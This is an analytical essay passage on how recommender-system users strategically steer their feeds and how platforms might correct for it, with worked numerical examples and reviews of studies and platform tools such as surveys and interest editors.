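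Researchers may not be able to reconstruct what users saw. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares the posts shown to test accounts on TikTok and Instagram during election campaigns with what the platforms' research data services later returned. By then, some posts had become unavailable because of deletions, moderation or changes to an account's visibility. Without a record of the posts a user scrolled past, researchers can't tell which ones the user chose not to like.

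Browser extensions like Mozilla's avoid some of these problems because they record recommendations as they appear. With volunteers' consent, researchers could use a similar tool to test whether people act differently because they expect to be measured, without needing a platform's help. They could give people a fixed set of videos and randomly choose which they watch logged in to their own account and which they watch logged out. If people skipped more of the videos they enjoy when logged in, they would probably be protecting their feeds. The researchers would need to ask separately which videos people enjoyed, and whether they skipped any for privacy instead.

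## Proposed corrections and how far they work

Platforms can seldom tell from their logs how much users are steering, or towards what. Researchers and companies have proposed corrections anyway. Some change the weight given to engagement signals, some are meant to remove users' reason to steer, and some involve asking users directly what they want.

### Relying less on the signal

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how to judge people by data they can manipulate. A search engine, for example, ranks websites by text that their owners can change. Frankel and Kartik prove that the judgements become more accurate if whoever makes them commits to giving the data less weight than seems justified.

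This illustrative example adds random noise to their model. A video platform wants to estimate how much each user likes cookery videos. Liking has a variance of 1 across users. Watch time equals liking, plus noise with a variance of 1, plus a shift caused by steering. People steer harder when watch time counts for more, so the shift equals the platform's weight on watch time, w, multiplied by a personal trait with a variance of 2. The trait is positive for people who watch extra to get more cookery videos and negative for people who cut their viewing short to get fewer. Liking, noise and the trait are independent and each have a mean of zero.

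If the platform estimates liking as w × watch time, its average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w² + 2w⁴

The first term comes from giving liking too little weight, the second from noise, and the third from steering. Before users respond to the platform's rule, there is no third term, and the best weight is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5. Once users respond to that weight, the error rises to 0.625.

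The platform can then retrain on the new data. If users are responding to an old weight, the weight that best fits their behaviour is

new w = 1 ÷ (2 + 2 × old w²)

Retraining moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.40, then 0.43, then 0.42, and it settles near 0.424, where the error is 0.576. This weight is stable but not optimal, because the platform could lower the error to 0.570 by committing to 0.385 instead.

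A weight of 0.424 fits the data best, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. A lower weight also gives users less reason to steer, which makes watch time a better guide to what they like. For a small reduction, the gain from better data is therefore larger than the loss from the worse fit.

The platform keeps this gain only if it doesn't refit the weight to new data. With users responding to 0.385, the engineers would find that a weight of 0.435 fits better and seems to cut the error to 0.565. If they adopted it, users would steer harder, and further retraining would bring the weight back to 0.424. Users also have to believe that the lower weight will last, and they couldn't check this in X's published code, which leaves out the weights.

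Most of the improvement in this example comes from retraining, and the commitment reduces the remaining error by only about 1%. In Frankel and Kartik's own example, which has no noise, retraining settles at a weight of 0.68, above the optimum of 0.59. By their formula, the commitment cuts the error from about 0.32 to 0.29. Commitment can help far more when the people with the lowest true values manipulate the most, as when sellers of poor products buy the most fake reviews. In extreme cases of this kind, it turns an almost useless retrained rule into an almost perfect one. Retraining may also fail to settle at all, as happened in some simulations in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

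Frankel and Kartik show that the advice reverses if the platform cares enough about the trait behind the manipulation. In a simple version of their model, this happens once the trait makes up more than about 38% of what the platform wants to estimate. A music service choosing what to play next week may be in that position, because a listener's wish for fewer ballads is part of what it needs to predict.

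Whether a lower weight reduces distortion also depends on what users want. In the model, people who gain from a higher estimate always gain more from an even higher one, and only the effort of manipulation limits them. But feed users often want a particular amount of something. Suppose a listener wants ballads to fill 10% of their feed, and the service plays half as many as their behaviour suggests they want. The listener then has to behave as if they wanted 20%, so the lower weight increases the distortion.

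### Three changes for new users

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes to the platform in their model, where a short trial determines each user's later recommendations.

One change is to over-represent the minority, for instance by adding copies of its members' records to the training data. Suppose that 100 users have empty records, 45 of them from the minority, and that each group likes only its own content. The platform would normally show all 100 users majority content, which 55 of them like. If it counts the minority more heavily, it shows them all minority content, which 45 like. This helps the minority but hurts the majority, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that total welfare may fall. Copying also gives more weight to any distortion in the records, such as minority users' skips of mainstream videos they like.

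Another proposal is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises that watching or skipping some type of content won't affect recommendations. Haupt and colleagues argue that the ability to make such promises can't reduce welfare, because limiting a platform's options never creates new equilibria. This isn't true of games in general, where a limit can create a bad equilibrium by removing the move that would have upset it.

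The earlier recalculated example provides a test. There, 45% of users belong to the minority, and its members skip mainstream videos to avoid being mistaken for the majority. The results of a promise to ignore mainstream viewing depend on what the platform shows people it can't place:

| | Minority user | Majority user |
|---|---|---|
| No promise, minority skips mainstream videos | 1.92 | 1.48 |
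| Promise, unplaced users get mainstream content | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| Promise, unplaced users get majority content | 1.03 | 2.43 |

In the middle row, minority users have no reason to skip mainstream videos. The platform therefore learns that both groups like these videos and can use them as a safe default, which benefits everyone.

The last row applies if the platform recommends only majority or minority content, as in Haupt and colleagues' example. Majority users who watched only mainstream videos now look the same as users who watched nothing, so most of the users the platform can't classify belong to the majority, and it shows all unclassified users majority content. A minority user's enjoyment during the trial rises from 0.30 to 0.57, but their chance of getting minority content afterwards falls from 100% to 28%. Haupt and colleagues concede that, in their example, improving the trial makes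 the recommendations worse. The average over all users still rises, from 1.68 to 1.80, but minority users, whom the promise was supposed to let watch freely, are much worse off.

Promising to ignore views of the wrong content can hurt one group without helping anyone. Suppose everyone already watches honestly, and the platform promises to ignore views of majority videos. It can no longer recognise majority users, so it shows them mainstream content. Their payoff falls from 2.30 to 2.25, while the minority's stays at 2.22. A platform could avoid this by not making the promise, but only if it knew its users' real tastes well enough to predict the result.

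Users also have to change their habits, which may outlast the reason for them, as they did in Treiman and colleagues' experiments.

The remaining proposal is to change what people see during the trial. If the platform left out mainstream videos and split the trial evenly between majority and minority content, nobody would have a mainstream video to skip. The chance that an honest minority user finishes with a minority video on record would rise from 26% to 36%, but their enjoyment during the trial would fall from 0.60 to 0.45. Haupt and colleagues prove that more informative trial content improves later recommendations, but they assume that users watch honestly.

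### Modelling strategy and subtracting it

A platform could also estimate how people distort their behaviour and correct for it. Björkegren and colleagues tested this approach in Kenya with 1,557 people and a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. The app resembled digital lending services that use such data to decide how much to lend.

1. The researchers paid participants to change particular behaviours, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts, and measured how far each behaviour moved. This showed how costly each one was to manipulate.
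2. They used these costs to build decision rules that allowed for manipulation in advance, giving less weight to useful but easily changed behaviours.
3. They offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners, and compared the new rules with standard ones.

Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier to manipulate than calls. People also had more trouble changing complicated quantities, such as how much the length of their calls varied, than simple averages.

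The correction worked well even when the researchers explained the rules to participants. Under those conditions, the standard rules lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, and the new rules lost about 8%.

However, the researchers had three kinds of information that a recommender usually lacks. They knew what the participants wanted, because they were paying participants for it. They knew the facts that the rules were supposed to predict, such as income. And they told participants about the rules, so they had a good idea of what people believed. In a feed, one listener skips a ballad to hear fewer ballads, another skips it because they dislike it, and a third skips it because they wrongly think that finishing a song triggers more advertisements.

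Suppose 40 out of 100 listeners skip a ballad. All 40 may dislike it, or 20 may dislike it while the other 20 enjoy it but skip it to avoid being recommended more like it. The log is the same in both cases. A randomised test might show that about half of the skips are strategic, and the service could then correct its estimate of how many listeners like the song from 60 to about 80. It still wouldn't know which of the 40 enjoyed the song, which it needs to know to make personal recommendations.

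Cen, Ilyas and Mądry consider such corrections extremely difficult on social media, because users differ widely, can respond in many ways and act for reasons the platform can't observe. The correction also changes what users should do. If a service starts treating some skips as signs of enjoyment, listeners who learn of it have to find another way to ask for fewer ballads. A mistaken model can also do harm. In Milli and Dragan's data, the robot that looked for hidden meaning in people's actions did worse than the one that took those actions literally.

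Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation sometimes improves predictions, because the people willing to make the effort may be the ones the designer is looking for. This is quite likely on a feed. Someone who watches a dull cookery video to the end to get more cookery videos has shown a strong interest in cookery, and a platform that subtracted the extra viewing would lose that information.

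### Removing the reason to steer

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry would rather make steering unnecessary. They call a platform κ-trustworthy (κ is the Greek letter kappa) for a given user if it meets two conditions:

- The user can't get a better long-run payoff by acting strategically than by responding naively to each item.
- The naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ.

The second condition excludes platforms that give users no reason to steer their recommendations but are useless to them. For example, if a service recommended only videos that everyone hates, users would gain nothing by steering.

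The film service in Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's repeated game fails the first condition for the viewer who likes most horror films and a few comedies, because that viewer can raise their payoff from 1/2 to about 4/5 by ignoring every comedy. The service is trustworthy for someone who likes every horror film and no comedies. Clicking honestly already gives that viewer a feed that is 99% horror, so the service meets both conditions for any κ up to 0.99.

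By this definition, a platform only has to look after the interests that would otherwise make its users steer. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give three reasons why users might need to protect those interests themselves. The platform may have no user model that fits them. Their mood or purpose may change in ways the platform can't see. Or the algorithm may respond badly to honest behaviour, for instance by following one click with a flood of similar content.

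One proposed correction is to let people choose between several algorithms, which helps most when moods change. For example, the film service could offer separate horror and comedy feeds. The viewer who mostly prefers horror would choose the horror feed and click on whatever they liked, for a payoff of 4/5. The service would then get accurate data about their taste in horror films, but it would learn nothing about which comedies they enjoy, because they would no longer see any.

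Cen, Ilyas and Mądry claim that a choice of algorithms leaves users at least as well off as a single one. This is true if the old algorithm remains available and people choose what is good for them, but the impulsive user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model might keep opening the most tempting feed. The feeds also need to be separate, because if clicks in the comedy feed affected the horror feed, viewers would again have a reason to steer their recommendations.

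Some platforms already offer such a choice. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a Following feed that shows the newest posts first. Clicks in that feed can't change this order, so users have no reason to limit them unless they think Facebook also uses them elsewhere. Meta's *User Control* lists other options, including a tab for reels that friends have liked or shared and custom feeds on Threads about chosen topics or people.

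Cen, Ilyas and Mądry also recommend feedback channels, so that people can say that something is wrong instead of hinting at it. Frequent complaints from one user would suggest that none of the platform's models fits them. They expect that feedback requiring some effort will be more informative than a casual click, but warn that users will find constant requests for it annoying.

They argue for both recommendations without testing them. In their definition, they also assume that users know how the algorithm works, and they deliberately leave out how trustworthy a platform seems. A real platform could therefore meet both conditions and still receive distorted data from people who don't believe it. Some platforms may not want to be trustworthy, because they gain from users' steering and run little risk of losing those users.

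### Asking people about what they see

Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) reports that since 2019 the company has asked people "Is this post worth your time?" and used the answers to rank posts. People answer surveys about very few of the posts they see, so a platform that uses surveys has to predict their answers for the rest.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company uses survey ratings to help rank short videos. Each day, it asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. It adjusts the results for who is asked and who answers. It then trains a small model to predict good ratings, with the main system's engagement predictions among the inputs. Videos with high predicted ratings get a modest boost in the ranking,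 and those with low ones move down.

The new model's predictions were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb it replaced. Its precision was 63.2%, up from 48.3% for the rule of thumb, so more than a third of the videos it identified as good matches were not. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

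The test shows that survey answers contain useful information that the old ranking missed, and that a platform doesn't always have to give up engagement to use it. The test is weaker evidence about steering, because the model depends partly on predictions of likes and viewing and can reproduce distortions in them. Meta also measured success with the kind of survey question it had trained the model on, so the result can't show whether people were more satisfied with their time on Facebook.

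Broader satisfaction is hard to change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of platforms' experience, reports that a 2018 change to Facebook's ranking increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by only 0.5%. Even large product changes have mostly not had a statistically significant effect on whether people are satisfied with Facebook or think it cares about them. Effects on outcomes such as well-being and polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. The review warns against concluding from such results that platforms don't affect these outcomes, partly because tests on individual users don't measure how publishers respond to a new ranking.

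*Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023), a WIRED article, describes an academic study that tried a more direct approach on Facebook. Meta employees, non-profit groups and researchers from several universities changed the ranking of volunteers' feeds to respond to their feedback over several months. No results seem to have appeared by late 2026. The design suits the question because it gives volunteers time to see how their answers change their feeds. But once they know this, they have a reason to answer strategically, so the researchers would need a separate measure of what they valued.

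### Controls that let users edit their interests

In December 2025, Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, a tool for its short videos. According to Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025), it shows users an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them boost, mute or replace topics, or type in new ones. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* says that since June 2026 the tool has also covered the main feed and the Explore page, so one edit applies everywhere. WeRSM's *Instagram’s New ‘Your Algorithm’ Tool Lets You Edit Your Reels Recommendations* points out that TikTok's earlier Manage Topics feature offers only broad categories.

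Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, explain how Meta's system works:

1. A language model reads a sample of the user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "painting".
2. The system keeps an interest only if enough of the user's past actions support it, then shows the user a selection.
3. The user can add or suppress interests. An edit overrides anything the system later infers from behaviour, until the user changes it.
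4. For an added interest, the system looks for matching videos, raises them in the ranking and may reserve a few of the top positions for them.
5. It counts how many matching videos the user has seen recently and promotes the topic less as the count rises.

The third step addresses a common complaint that the effects of older buttons may be weak or wear off. On Facebook, for example, pressing "Show more" or "Show less" changes the ranking only temporarily, so people who know this have a reason to keep pressing. The fifth step could remove a reason to steer, because the ballad listener could play the song if they could ask for ballads and trust the service not to recommend too many.

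The evidence so far covers accuracy and delivery. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users rated as accurate about 88.5% of the interests they saw. In an offline test, about 81% of the model's first ten suggestions matched interests that users had confirmed, but the model's low combined score for precision and coverage implies that those ten missed most of what users cared about.

Guo and colleagues also ran a randomised test in which they removed parts of the system one after another. After people added an interest, same-day delivery of matching videos fell by 8.7 percentage points without the ranking boost, by a further 11.1 without the reserved positions and by another 13.7 without the dedicated search for matching videos. The size of each loss depends on the order of removal. The test shows that edits change what people see, which could not be assumed for the "Not interested" buttons examined in earlier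 audits. It leaves open whether people with the tool stop rationing their likes or hurrying past videos they enjoy.

Users may still have reasons to adjust their behaviour. Their responses to the newly supplied videos go back into the ordinary learning process, so a user who adds painting as an interest and then watches one dull painting video to the end still influences what the system recommends next. Stated interests also cannot replace behaviour entirely. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which lets people control a recommender with written requests, combines those requests with engagement signals because users will put only a small part of their preferences into words.

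### Whether explicit feedback is strategic too

Haupt and colleagues argue that a platform can use explicit feedback without worrying that users are acting strategically, because people don't have to give up anything they enjoy to press a button. For example, a user can watch a video and still ask for fewer like it.

This removes one source of distortion, but it doesn't make the answers sincere. Giving a false like doesn't reduce a user's enjoyment either, so someone who thinks it will improve their feed has little reason not to give one. One respondent in Haupt and colleagues' own survey reported pressing like on animal and comedy videos they don't care for when their feed gets too dark.

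In the music experiment by Cen and colleagues, participants rated more songs when told that ratings would count for more, and fewer when told that listening time would count for more. A missing rating is therefore hard to interpret, because the listener may have had no strong opinion of the song or may have thought ratings didn't matter.

The wording of the question probably matters. "Did you enjoy this song?" invites a strategic answer if the service uses it to decide what to play next, because the ballad listener's honest answer would bring more ballads. "Do you want to hear more songs like this?" asks directly for what the listener would otherwise try to signal, so the honest answer is also the useful one, provided the service does what the listener asks.

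A platform that only partly follows requests gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose someone wants cookery to make up 30% of their feed, and the platform averages this request with its own estimate of 20%. An honest request gets them 25%. To get 30%, they have to ask for 40%. Platforms that blend stated wishes with engagement data run this risk. A platform that gives requests priority over its own inferences mostly avoids it, but it also carries out requests that people make on impulse or based on a poor guess about what they will enjoy.

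Platforms can ask for signals that take more effort, which people who hardly care are less likely to send. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali shows that even a signal that takes a little extra effort can make it much easier for the user to steer the feed. But fewer people will send such signals, and those who do may be unusually committed or annoyed, so their answers may reveal little about everyone else. Effort also doesn't guarantee sincerity, since someone who badly wants a different feed may make the effort to exaggerate.

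### Telling users what counts

Users can respond to a promise or a new control only if they know about it, so most of these corrections require some disclosure. Platforms already disclose a little. For example, Meta's *Ranking and content* tells Facebook users that the company uses both deliberate actions, such as liking a post, and mere views to help predict what they care about.

In the Kenyan experiment, disclosure made the standard rules much less accurate because participants gained by looking like high earners, whether or not they were. In Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's model, by contrast, users' steering can't hurt a platform that shares their interests and keeps its algorithm fixed. Disclosure then works more like instructions for using the service.

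Suppose 200 people watch a video and 100 of them enjoy it. Only 30 of those 100 press like, because most don't know that likes affect recommendations. Of the 170 viewers who don't press like, 100 (59%) didn't enjoy the video. After the platform explains how likes are used, 60 of those who enjoyed it press like. Now 100 of the remaining 140 viewers (71%) didn't enjoy it, so the absence of a like is better evidence of dislike than before. But a seller who reads the same explanation may pay for 60 false likes, which would make half of the 120 likes worthless as evidence of enjoyment.

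If a platform tells viewers which signals count, sellers of fake engagement will find out too. The platform can give less weight to signals that are easy to fake in bulk, as Björkegren and colleagues' method would, or use some signals only to choose the feed of the person who produced them. The second approach would make fake likes worthless to sellers, because they couldn't change anyone else's feed, but honest likes would still help the viewer who gave them. However, the platform could no longer use those likes to learn about the tastes of similar people.

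Disclosure can also correct false beliefs. If users think that watching a mainstream video marks them as members of the wrong group, a clear statement that it doesn't could restore honest viewing, at least among people who read and believe it. The statement would have to be true and remain true after later updates to the system.

Many users share only some of the platform's interests. If people who want to spend less time on video apps learn that watch time affects their feeds and adjust their viewing, the platform gets a better signal of what they want, and they may get calmer feeds. But the platform also loses viewing time, so it has a reason not to explain the rule too clearly.
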